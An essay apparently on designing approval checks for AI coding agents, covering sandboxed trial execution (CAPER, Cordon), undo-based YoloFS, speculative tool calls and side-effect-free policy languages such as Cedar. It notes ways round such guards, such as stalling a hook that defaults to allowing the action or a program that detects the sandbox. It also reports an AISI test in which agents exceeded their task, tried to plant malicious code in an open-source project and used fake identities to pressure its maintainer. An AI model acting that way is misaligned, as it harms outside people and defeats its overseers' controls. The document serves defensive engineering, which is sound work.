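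Making the check idempotent, as Kubernetes requires of mutating webhooks, helps only if the agent repeats the same call. Both companies tell the agent to look for a different approach, so its next call will probably contain a new command or address, which the check will treat as a new case.

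## Running an agent's command in a sandbox before approving it

AgentTrust reads a shell command without executing it, which avoids most side effects but limits the guard to what it can infer from the text. In *trial execution*, the guard instead runs the command in an isolated copy of the environment and observes the result before deciding whether to approve it. There is a good argument for letting a check act deliberately in this way.

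### What a command's text leaves out

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two workspaces in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. In both, the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` program reads the definition of `clean` from a project file called the Makefile. In one workspace, the Makefile deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in the other it deletes the source code and the repository's history. A guard that receives only the command has the same input in both cases, so whichever verdict it gives will be wrong in one of them.

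The guard could read the Makefile too. But a Makefile can call a script that calls another script, or a compiled program that is very hard to read.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 52 of them, a filter that judged commands by their text contributed to the problem. To block deletion this way, a filter has to recognise every program and programming-language function that can delete a file. People also struggle to judge commands by their text, and 31 reports involved approval prompts that gave the user too little information about what a command would do. Most of the reports are GitHub issues, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

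### How CAPER tests a command

Wu and colleagues built a trial-execution system called CAPER. It handles each shell command in five steps:

1. **Snapshot.** CAPER saves the state of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. **Trial run.** It runs the command in that container with the network off and a time limit. A tracing program records which files the command opens, which connections it attempts and what it prints. CAPER holds the output back from the agent.
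3. **Effects report.** CAPER condenses the trace into a report of at most 8 kilobytes. The report lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output and reads of credential files. For small text files, it also shows what changed.
4. **Verdict.** A separate language model reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
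5. **Commit or roll back.** After "allow", the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. After "block", CAPER replaces the container with a fresh one made from the snapshot, and the agent receives the reason.

An allowed command runs only once, in the sandbox, and approving it means keeping the result. Because there is no second run, nothing can change between the check and the use, as it could with LangChain's image download.

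In one recorded task, the agent ran a script that was supposed to check the project's dependencies. The script read a credentials file and tried to contact outside servers, although nothing in the request or the command suggested it would. The connections failed because the network was off. The report listed the connection attempts and the credentials file, and the approver blocked the command.

CAPER has side effects even with the network off. In the experiments, the approver was an OpenAI model that CAPER reached through an outside service, so each check disclosed the conversation and some file changes to other companies. CAPER withholds the contents of files it identifies as sensitive.

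### What the trial run adds

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two benchmarks. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts a coding agent in a working project folder and scores the agent on its actions and the state it leaves behind. Wu and colleagues used the 682 SABER tasks that need only shell commands. Each task can lead to a particular harm, such as a leaked credential or deleted data.

The other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, is built from tasks by Zhong and colleagues. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the agent is asked to run a tool that does the requested job but also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, in which the tool does only the requested job. Blocking the command in a harmless version is therefore always a false alarm.

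The table compares CAPER with six existing systems and with no approval. All the runs in it used the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Approval system | Harm on SABER | Safely completed on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safely completed on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | — |
| CARE, which applies rules to the command's text | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
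| Three guard models | 16.0–18.8% | 44.7–53.1% | 62.7–94.1% | 2.0–18.6% | 0–15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, which lets the agent undo its changes | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | — |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The systems that judged text barely distinguished dangerous tasks from the matching harmless ones. One guard model blocked 8.8% of the harmful commands and 8.8% of the harmless ones. CAPER blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and only one of the 102 harmless ones.

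YoloFS-Ext suits CAPER particularly well because the harm is always a change to a local file, which comparing files before and after the run can reveal. SABER's harms are more varied, and CAPER's lead there is smaller. CAPER blocked 23.7% of the commands it reviewed on SABER. The benchmark has no matching harmless cases, so the number of unnecessary blocks is unknown, but the agent safely completed fewer tasks with CAPER than with no approval step.

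Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their figures are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the service Anthropic's customers get. The comparison in which they replaced only that classifier with CAPER is probably the fairest in the study. On SABER, 10.0% of tasks then ended in harm, down from 14.8%. On YoloFS-Ext, the share dropped to 6.9%, compared with 62.7% under the original classifier.

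Trial execution also took little time. The sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approver typically took about three seconds to decide, with or without the effects report.

### Predicting the effects instead

An older way to learn what an action might do is to have a language model predict the result. ToolEmu, a 2024 system for finding risky behaviour in agents, has a model simulate the tool and write its output. The tool never runs, so the emulation can't delete a file or send an email. But as Wu and colleagues point out, the model's prediction may differ from what the code does.

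In a test on YoloFS-Ext, the approver received a model's prediction of the command's effects instead of CAPER's report. The model read the command and up to 16 files to make this prediction.

| What the approver read besides the conversation and command | Harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

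The two lower harm figures, four and eight tasks out of 102, are too close to show whether running the command or predicting its effects is safer. But in this test, running the command avoided nearly all the false alarms. The predictor couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every harmless twin that used one.

This narrows the case for trial execution. Prediction may be good enough where a false alarm does little harm, and it needs to contact no outside party except the model's provider. But an agent that works unattended would be of little use if its guard blocked most of the project tools it tried to run. Ordinary commands may be easier to judge than these twins, which Wu and colleagues designed to look identical to dangerous tasks.

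A report of the observed effects also helps only if the approver can interpret it. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model, the report cut false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

### YoloFS and the limits of undo

Zhong and colleagues put the safeguard in the file system. Their YoloFS lets an agent run commands without asking the user, but keeps every change separate from the real files until the user accepts it. After each command, the agent sees what changed and can return to an earlier state. By default, YoloFS also asks the user before a command reads anything in their home directory.

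For example, an agent might build a Rust project that has a dependency with a malicious build script. The script tries to change the user's settings and read the key the user uses to log in to other machines. YoloFS stages the change, which the agent can undo, but stops the read and asks the user, because "once an agent reads a secret, it cannot unread it".

CAPER can let a command read a secret because it holds back the output and keeps the network off. If the approver blocks the command, CAPER discards the container and the agent never sees the secret. The disclosure becomes irreversible only when the secret reaches something the rollback doesn't cover, such as the agent's conversation or an outside server.

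In Zhong and colleagues' own test of YoloFS, agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the changes stayed staged, so a user could still have rejected them. YoloFS did less well in Wu and colleagues' larger test. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 3 of those 66 ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 tasks in which it undid nothing. The main weakness is that the agent that chose the command also has to notice what went wrong. The harm figures include staged changes that the user hasn't reviewed yet, so they overstate the harm that would reach the real files.

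On SABER, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 19.7% with no approval. A credential can't be recalled after the agent has sent it, as Wu and colleagues explain, but these two numbers are weak evidence for that. Their margins of error overlap, and YoloFS ran inside Claude Code while the agent without approval ran in SABER's own software.

The breakdown by type of harm also fits the explanation only partly. With YoloFS, harm in the outbound-network tasks doubled from 9.6% to 19.2%, as expected. But information leaks fell slightly, and file-system destruction, where undo should help most, rose from 14.9% to 27.7%. Wu and colleagues' version of YoloFS also never blocked anything, so it apparently lacked the permission requests that protect secrets.

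### A trial run is a real run

Wu and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, writing that "Pre-execution is a real execution". Rollback restores only the container's files. If a command sends a request or writes to a remote service, it does so before the approver decides, and CAPER can't undo it. They therefore advise anyone who deploys the system to isolate the trial, for example with a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder.

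This isolation makes the trial less accurate. With the network off, a command that installs a package can't download it, so the report describes a failed installation. A placeholder reply could also make the program behave differently than it would with a real one. SABER has the same tradeoff because it replaces outside services with simulated ones. As *SABER* acknowledges, this prevents real leaks but limits what the benchmark can measure about effects on those services.

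Wu and colleagues suggest that a deployment could allow approved sites such as package registries, because a rollback removes whatever the command downloads. But a rollback can't undo the request itself, which the registry receives and can record even if the approver then blocks the command. A hostile program might also be able to put private data into a request to an approved site. Allowing the site may well be worth it, but the check then has an effect outside the sandbox.

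A single trial can also mislead. A program may behave differently at another time, or detect the sandbox and delay its harm. An attacker might also spread the harm over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to CAPER, so the results don't show how well it would work against one.

### Cordon: hold the message until the task is finished

CAPER judges one command at a time, while Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues, waits and judges the task as a whole. Cordon applies changes to local files in a *shadow state*, a separate version of the workspace that the agent can see and keep working on. It puts outward-facing actions in an outbox and records each one's destination and content. It also records which earlier results each change or action came from.

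At validation, Cordon examines all of this together. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real workspace and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

In the outage report example, Cordon can trace the Slack message back through the summary to the log that contained the API key. It can therefore block the message even if the exact key no longer appears in it. A filter that searched only the message for known secrets would miss this case.

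The outbox suits an email or a Slack message, because the agent can usually continue without an answer. A web search is harder to hold back, since the agent needs the results for its next step. Cordon blocks commands from accessing the network by default, but if a tool declares that it needs access, Cordon connects it through a proxy with a list of permitted hosts. Those requests presumably leave before Cordon has validated the task.

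Cordon caught every violation in 45 risky workflows, which combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. An unguarded agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. The stand-ins for existing defences missed 26 and detected 5 only after the effect had occurred.

Cordon also depends on trial execution. In one workflow, an agent investigating a checkout problem ran a helper command that looked routine but wrote to a sensitive login configuration. Cordon caught this because the command had run in the shadow state, where the write was visible.

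Cordon's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks. All 45 workflows were also dangerous, so a system that blocked everything would have scored just as well. In separate tests on ordinary tasks, they found that Cordon did not lower the agent's success rate, which was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one benchmark, and 100% either way on another.

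Chen and colleagues report that Cordon shortened tasks by about a quarter, excluding the time spent waiting for approval. With that time included, the average task took 31.4 seconds if the user approved the risky actions, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. If the user rejected them, the average was 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early.

In 15 trials of local rollback, Cordon undid the failed step every time, and the agent's task could resume. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 unwanted differences in the files, and the task could never resume.

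### What may run before the agent asks for it

Some researchers run actions early only to save time, because an agent often waits minutes for a test or a build. The software around the agent can guess its next tool call and start it in advance, so the result is ready if the agent asks for that call. This is called *speculative execution*, and its designers have had to decide which actions are safe to start before anyone has committed to them.

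*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) permits a call to run early, based on a guess, if it meets at least one of three conditions. The call may be free of side effects, a category in which Fareed includes read-only calls such as GET requests. It may be idempotent, in the sense that the correct call will overwrite whatever the wrong guess did. Or the software may hold back the call's external effects until it has confirmed the guess. All other calls have to wait, however much time an early start would save.

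These conditions don't all work for an approval check, because a refused action differs from a wrong guess.

| Condition for running early | After a wrong guess | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The software discards the result | An outside server still has the request |
| Idempotent | The correct call overwrites the wrong one | No correct call follows, so the effect remains |
| Held until commit | The software drops the held effect | The software drops the held effect |

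Only holding effects back works equally well in both situations. CAPER does this with files and output, and Cordon also does it with messages.

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMEM*, object to idempotency as a test even for speculation. Deleting a file is idempotent, since doing it twice has the same result as doing it once, but deleting the wrong file still loses it. Fareed's stricter wording avoids some of this problem, because a later call to delete the right file wouldn't restore the wrong one. Song and colleagues ask instead whether an early call could have an irreversible effect that others can see. Each tool's developer answers this in a label which, like `readOnlyHint` in MCP, is only as reliable as the developer.

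They also show why confidence can't replace such a label. In a simulation with streams of 400 calls, running every guess caused an average of 124 wrong irreversible actions per stream. Running risky calls only when the software was fairly confident still caused 40. Making all risky calls wait necessarily caused none, but delayed about 41 correct calls. In a separate test on real model outputs, some wrong guesses looked almost as reliable as right ones.

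Two other systems rely on isolation. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) guesses which calls an agent will make and runs them in private copies of the workspace, with network sends blocked. It doesn't run calls with irreversible or untraceable effects ahead of time. Before using a result, it confirms that the files the call read haven't changed since, which closes the check-to-use gap. Agents finished coding tasks about 1.3 times as fast, and an audit of 4,010 validation decisions found none that wrongly accepted a result. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also excludes effects it can't isolate. It reuses a result only if the agent finally requests the same action from the same starting state.

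Read-only calls aren't safe to start early if they contact an outside service. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ghost Tool Calls* that the service can learn what the user probably wants from a call even if the agent later abandons it. Of the twelve policies they tested, only those that changed or suppressed the call before it was sent reduced what an observer could infer; read-only restrictions and lists of permitted services did not.

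### When a safety test reached real people

Researchers also run whole agents in test environments to learn whether a model is safe. Like a trial run of a single action, these tests can have external effects. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their public release, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations.

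According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a challenge in a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the model developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

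In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

The agents used a connection that AISI had allowed, so they didn't break out of their sandbox. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems but wasn't set up to protect anyone on the internet. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on July 28, about three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and to notify the users it had contacted. This was compensation in the sense used for Atomix, since it couldn't undo messages people had already received.

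AISI describes the conditions as unusual and doesn't know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure how far the agents understood that their actions were real. Some tasks were misconfigured, so an agent could wrongly conclude that it had to go outside the permitted scope to solve them. AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring to these tests, and will require a justification for internet access.

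A sandboxed command can still affect outside systems if the network was supposed to be off but wasn't. Anthropic reports four incidents in cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet.

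## What guard code must satisfy to be free of side effects

A trial run depends on its sandbox for safety, and one wrong network setting can make the sandbox fail. A pure check avoids that risk because it runs nothing and sends nothing. But a check must be pure for every possible input, and engineers can't test them all. They therefore need rules they can enforce in how they build and run the guard.

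### Five requirements

1. *The verdict depends only on inputs that the check declares.* Otherwise the same request can get different verdicts, as with the sample Kubernetes webhook that refuses some users on Tuesdays, and nobody can work out later why a call went through. A check that needs the time should receive it as an input.
2. *The check sends nothing over the network, writes no files and starts no other programs.* ingress-nginx broke this rule by starting nginx, CodeRabbit by starting RuboCop, and GitLab's CI Lint by sending requests.
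3. *The check always finishes within a known time.* If it doesn't answer, the software has to fall back on a default. When an HTTP hook fails, Claude Code's default is to let the action go ahead, so someone who can stall the hook may be able to get past it.
4. *The check holds no secrets or privileges that it doesn't need.* If it turns out to run an outsider's code after all, the code then finds little worth taking.
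5. *The object that the check approves is the very object that the software later uses.* LangChain's validator approved one network address, and the download code could then connect to another.

The last three requirements go beyond purity, because a pure check could still hold a password it never uses or approve a file that somebody then replaces.

An operator can enforce much of this from outside by running the guard in a process with no network, no writable files, an empty environment and a time limit. The guard's author can go further and write the check in a language that cannot express side effects.

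### Checks inside ordinary programs

Programmers have long had a similar problem with checks inside their own code. A Java *assertion* tests a condition the programmer believes is true and stops the program with an error if it is false. Java ignores assertions unless the user turns them on, so a program has to work the same with or without them.

The Java documentation's *Programming With Assertions* shows how a side effect in an assertion can break a program. In its example, an assertion removes the empty entries from a list and tests whether it removed any. The program works during testing, when assertions are on, but in normal use, when they are off, the empty entries stay in the list. The fix is to remove the entries first and then assert that the removal succeeded. The guide makes one exception, for assertions that change data only other assertions use. For example, one assertion can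 save a copy of a list so that a later one can compare the two.

*EXP06-J. Expressions used in assertions must not produce side effects*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University's SEI, notes that tools can easily find side effects in the assertion itself. If the assertion calls other functions, a programmer may have to tell the tool which of those functions have no side effects.

The Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation for specifying what Java code must do, has stricter rules. Tools can turn a JML specification into checks that run with the program. According to *Pure methods*, a guide to one such tool, OpenJML, any function used in a specification must leave the program's existing state unchanged, terminate, and not depend on the system clock or environment variables. These rules are close to the first three requirements for guard code.

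A JML programmer labels functions without side effects as pure, and OpenJML verifies the label, whereas Kubernetes accepts the `sideEffects` field without verifying it. In the guide's example, OpenJML rejects the label on a function that increases a counter. It also doesn't allow a specification to call an unlabelled function, even one that only compares two numbers, so a programmer who forgets the label gets a warning.

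### Side effects that the program cannot see

A strict ban on side effects rules out many useful functions. For example, a function might store the result of a slow calculation to answer faster next time, which changes the program's state but never the function's answers. Barnett and colleagues argued in the 2004 paper *99.44% pure* that specifications should be able to use such functions, and developed the idea in a later version.

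Barnett, Naumann and colleagues (2006), in *Allowing State Changes in Specifications*, call a function *observationally pure* if the code that calls it cannot observe its side effects. If *Q* is a condition that calls the function *f*, their criterion is

assert *Q*[*f*] ≅ skip

Here "skip" is an instruction that does nothing, and ≅ means that the rest of the program behaves the same whichever side of it runs. A function with a private cache can satisfy this condition, because each call returns the same answer as a fresh calculation would.

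Whether the side effect stays hidden depends on the code around the function. If a programmer adds another function that returns the number of entries in the cache, callers can find out whether anyone has used *f*, even though *f* hasn't changed. Naumann's *Observational Purity and Encapsulation* therefore treats observational purity as a property of a whole class, the unit into which Java programmers group data and functions. Barnett and colleagues propose to verify it with methods designed for confidentiality, in which a tool treats the cache as secret and checks that it doesn't influence what callers receive. Cok and Leavens adapted the theory for JML.

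This standard is too weak for guard code. Barnett and colleagues count only effects that are visible in the programming language, so they accept, for example, writing to a log file that the rest of the program never reads. By the same reasoning, a DNS lookup would be acceptable if the program could not tell afterwards it had happened. That is reasonable when proving facts about a program, because the supplier's name server isn't part of the program. But a guard exists partly to protect information from people outside the program, including some who run name servers.

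The idea still works if everybody counts as a possible observer. A DNS lookup then has a side effect, because an outside server can see it unless the resolver already has the answer. Using a private cache usually doesn't have one, but it can. Krishnan and Monrose reconstructed people's searches from a DNS resolver's cache. Similarly, a guard that shared one cache among several users could reveal, by answering unusually fast, that someone else had asked about the same link. Keeping a separate cache for each user would prevent this.

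Whether logging counts as a side effect is harder to decide, because it depends on who reads the logs. A company may send its logs to an outside monitoring service, and writing a log entry can even run code, as happened with Log4j. A simple solution is for the check to return its reasons with its verdict and for the calling software to write the log entry. This keeps the check pure and preserves the audit trail, and engineers can decide separately what to leave out of the log and who may read it.

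### Policy languages without input or output

Amazon's Cedar is an open-source language for writing policies, which are rules about who may do what. According to its documentation, Cedar "has no facilities for I/O" (input and output), so a policy can't read a file or contact a server. Every policy also terminates. A very long one could still use up time or memory, so the developers recommend a length limit for policies from untrusted authors.

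A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action based on the user, the action, the thing acted on and a *context* record. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the application supplies all these facts, including the current time or the user's network address if a rule needs them. Cedar refuses a request unless some rule permits it, and one matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of permissions. Because rules have no side effects, Cedar can evaluate them in any order and get the same result.

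Cutler and colleagues proved properties of this kind for a model of Cedar written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs apply to the model, and the evidence that the working software matches it comes from the team's tests comparing the two on many random inputs. Leaving out side effects didn't make Cedar slow. On three example applications, it was between 43 and 81 times as fast as Rego, a more general policy language, though most of the team that reported this worked at Amazon.

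A rule in Google's Common Expression Language (CEL) is a single expression that computes a result from the values it receives, with no I/O and no unbounded loops. A program that uses CEL can add functions, so a rule is free of side effects only if the functions it calls are too.

Kubernetes evaluates admission rules written in CEL, a restricted language, inside its own server. Unlike webhooks, these rules don't require Kubernetes to send the object elsewhere or rely on an author's declaration about side effects.

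Open Policy Agent (OPA), whose policies are written in Rego, gives policy authors more freedom. Its `http.send` function lets a policy send a web request during evaluation, for example to fetch the current list of employees. The check then has an external effect, and it may allow SSRF if the address comes from the request under review. An operator can disable the function by giving OPA a *capabilities* file that lists the built-in functions available to policies. Removing only `http.send` would still leave Rego's DNS lookup function, a channel like the one in Helm's templates, so listing only functions known to be safe is more reliable than removing dangerous ones by name.

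A reviewer doesn't have to read Cedar rules to be sure that none of them contacts a server. With OPA, this depends on how the operator configured it. OPA is still the more practical choice for a team that needs outside facts and has no other component to fetch them.

A pure language doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, especially when a fact is missing. One Cloud Please, a blog about cloud computing, describes a Cedar rule that forbids connections to an administration service unless a field in the context shows that the call came from the administrators' network. For calls from elsewhere, the application left the field out instead of setting it to false. This caused an error in the rule, so Cedar ignored it and allowed the call under another rule that permitted connections in general. Cedar's validator can catch such mistakes if the developers supply a *schema*, a description of the facts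 that each request may contain.

Applications also have to put their inputs into a standard form. Cedar's *Security requirement* says the language deliberately omits many operations for changing text, partly because they would make policies harder to analyse mathematically. For a link checker, other code must therefore first convert the different ways of writing an address into a single form. If that code makes a mistake, the rule can give the wrong result even though it has no side effects.

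### Amazon's use of Cedar for agents

Amazon's AgentCore is a service for running AI agents. Companies can attach Cedar policies to its gateway, which sits between an agent and its tools. Amazon made this feature generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

The gateway evaluates every tool call that passes through it and refuses any that no policy permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop's agent that may grant a bulk discount only if the customer has platinum status and orders at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the number of items comes from the tool call the model wrote. Both are declared inputs, but the policy's author must remember that an outsider may have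 influenced the number of items. The current time also arrives as a context value, so a rule can refuse refunds more than 90 days after an order.

Because evaluating a Cedar policy has no side effects, Cedar can determine in advance which tools the policy would always deny. The gateway leaves those tools out of the list it shows the agent, so the agent is unlikely to waste calls, and repeat checks, on them. For the same reason, a company can try a new policy on live traffic in a mode that only logs the verdicts. Doing this with a webhook that reserves resources would be risky, because each test would reserve them.

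Amazon has since extended the system. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) describes Cedar policies that keep each user's stored agent memories separate. In June, AgentCore Policy gained support for Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's content filters, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026). Jinno used them to block requests at the gateway in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (2026). A content filter has to read the text, so the gateway presumably sends it to the filtering service. Cedar's guarantees don't cover the filter's part of the decision.

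### Making sure the approved object is the one used

Even a correct verdict from a check with no side effects is useless if the checked object changes before the action runs. Linux's seccomp filter avoids one version of this problem by examining only data that cannot change.

Programs ask the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files or send data by making *system calls*. A seccomp filter inspects each call and determines whether the kernel should carry it out. When a program opens a file, the call contains a *pointer*, the location in memory where the program has stored the file's name, rather than the name itself. If a guard followed the pointer and approved the name, another part of the program could replace the name before the kernel read it.

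Seccomp filters can't follow pointers, so they check only the values in the call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this protects their users from the gap between check and use that is common in tools that intercept system calls. But it also means a filter can't allow one file and refuse another, because it can't read their names. The documentation also warns that filtering system calls "isn't a sandbox".

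A filter can pass a call to a separate supervisor program if the decision requires the file's name. The supervisor should copy the name into its own memory before deciding, so that the name can't change while it checks it. But if it then lets the original call continue, the kernel rereads the name from the program's memory, where it may have changed. The supervisor can avoid this by opening the approved file itself and handing the open file to the program.

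Reused names cause similar trouble over longer periods. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a rule that grants access to the user "alice". If she leaves the company and a different Alice takes the user name, the old rule gives the new Alice access. The documentation recommends permanent identifiers that are never reused.

If a coding agent gets approval to edit "lines 40 to 52" and the file then shifts, the approval can end up applying to code that nobody reviewed. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 640 edits to 224 Python files. Of the edits that gave only the line numbers to replace, 99.1% overwrote the wrong lines without reporting an error after the file had shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace failed with an error if that text had changed, and none silently changed the wrong place. An approval for a quoted passage therefore covers only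 that passage.

### Checking 9,930 commands without running them

The same study also tested a guard for shell commands. The guard doesn't run the proposed command, but makes three checks:

1. It asks the shell program bash to parse the command without executing it.
2. It looks for the named program on the machine.
3. It compares the command's options with a list of options that the program accepts.

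Althoubi tested this on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. The guard caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Parsing the command and looking for the program caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from real options that were missing from the guard's lists. When the guard skipped one ambiguous style of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% of valid commands and it still caught as many invalid ones.

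The detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the guard relies on the same sources that Althoubi used to confirm that the test commands were invalid. Althoubi created these commands by altering valid ones, then checked them with bash's parser, a search for the program, and options extracted from its help text. The guard was therefore almost certain to catch an invalid option whenever it had an option list for the tool, which it lacked for about 9% of tools. The false-alarm rate is more informative, because the valid commands came from a collection of human-written examples. As Althoubi acknowledges, validity is also different from safety, so the guard passes a correctly written command that deletes the wrong folder.

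The guard builds its option lists from each tool's manual page and from the output of `--help` and `-h`. Tools normally print their help text only when run, so building the lists presumably involved running them. The study doesn't describe isolating the tools. Running a tool just to get information can be dangerous in an untrusted project, since Claude Code's request for Yarn's version number was enough to run a project's code. The `-h` option also doesn't always mean "help". For the Linux command `shutdown`, it is an option for turning the machine off.

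The risk is smaller if, as Althoubi assumes, the agent may make mistakes but nobody is acting maliciously. The guard also builds each list only once and stores it, and later checks typically take 2.55 milliseconds. An engineer could make the guard safer by building the lists in a disposable environment with no network access and giving the guard only the finished lists. The guard would then compare text with data, although it would still start bash to parse each command. The lists would go out of date whenever somebody updated a tool.

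### What a pure check cannot see

A pure check can use only the information passed to it, which is the main objection to requiring purity. For example, the command `make clean` doesn't show what a project's Makefile deletes, but CAPER could detect the deletions by running the command in a sandbox. A guard limited to pure checks may therefore approve dangerous actions or refuse useful ones.

The best reply is to separate the evidence from the decision. Call the proposed action *a*, the current time *t* and the question that the guard needs answered *q*. The software then works in two stages:

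*e* = gather(*q*)

*v* = decide(*a*, *e*, *t*)

Gathering evidence may send a request or run a program, so the software treats it as a separate action that needs authorization, a log entry and isolation. The decision is a pure function of its inputs, including the recorded evidence *e*. Gathering evidence can still make the decision more accurate, but somebody has to permit it first. Only the gathering code needs network access, and an auditor can rerun the decision on the stored record without contacting anyone.

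Amazon supports a version of this design in AgentCore. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a post by Amazon engineers reproduced by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes an insurance company's agent that answers questions about claims. Users in the European Union may not see individual claim records. Cedar can't look up where a user is, so an *interceptor*, a piece of the customer's own code that can query databases and other services, first adds the user's region to the request. Cedar then applies the rule to the expanded request. Each stage writes to a log.

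The example separates the stages less strictly than it could. The interceptor also obtains temporary credentials for the user's data and adds them to the request before Cedar evaluates it. It therefore obtains credentials even for calls that Cedar then denies, and Cedar receives secrets that its rules don't need. Because the policy engine logs the full context of each decision, the credentials might also end up in the log. Obtaining them after approval would avoid these problems.

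The sample rules are also too lenient when evidence is missing. If the interceptor doesn't recognise a user, it records the region as "UNKNOWN". The region rules block only "EU" and "RESTRICTED", so they don't stop an unknown user from seeing claim records. This is demonstration code, and a company could easily fix it by permitting only listed regions.

### The link checker, rewritten

The link checker that examined the unpaid invoice contacted the supplier's server before refusing the link, which led to a program download. An illustrative version that separates evidence from decision could enforce the same policy, which allows only PDF documents on public servers, as follows:

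1. **Decide from the text.** A pure rule reads the link. It refuses immediately if the host is on the company's block list or if the link contains text from a list of known secrets. Otherwise, it replies that it needs the server's address and the type of content.
2. **Authorize the request.** A second pure rule decides whether the software may contact the server. It might allow one HEAD request to a known supplier, but ask a person about an unfamiliar host or a link containing a long code that could identify the recipient.
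3. **Gather the evidence.** A separate program, with no credentials and no route to the internal network, looks up the host name once. It confirms that the address is public, connects to that same address and sends the HEAD request without following redirects. It then records the link, the address, the content type, the time and any error.
4. **Decide from the record.** A pure rule receives the link, the record and the current time. It refuses if the record is missing, is more than a minute old or gives any type other than PDF. Here the record shows a program download, so the verdict is "deny".
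5. **Use what the rule approved.** For a link that passes, the gathering program downloads the file from the recorded address, confirms that it really is a PDF and gives the agent that copy. The agent never opens the link itself.

The second step has to be pure, because otherwise the software would need permission before it could ask for permission. If the rule or the person refuses, nothing leaves the company, and the agent has to do without the document or ask its user for another copy.

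Even with the rewrite, if the request goes ahead, the supplier learns that somebody looked up the host and asked about the file, and a single-use link may stop working. But the company has now accepted the disclosure in advance, for a link it had some reason to examine, and the request can't reach the company's internal servers.

### What the rewrite leaves unsolved

The evidence may be false. A server can describe a file as a PDF in its reply to the HEAD request and then send something else, so the last step inspects the downloaded file. A real PDF may still contain instructions meant to mislead the agent. A server might also recognise the gathering program and show it a harmless document. Giving the agent the same copy that the program inspected defeats this trick for a single file, but not for a site that the agent has to visit interactively.

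The gathering program also handles untrusted text, since the server's owner controls the reply. The program should therefore pass on only a few fixed fields, such as one content type from a known list. If it copied arbitrary text into the record, a later component might treat that text as instructions, as Log4j and the Java validators did.

Authorization is probably the hardest step to automate. Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts, so asking a person about every link would soon offer little protection. A rule can't always determine whether a code in a link identifies a customer, confirms a payment or only names a file. Looking the link up in an index of public addresses, as OpenAI does, would help with pages that anyone can find. But a link to an invoice sent to one customer would normally not be in the index, and such links are also the most likely to reveal who opened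 them.
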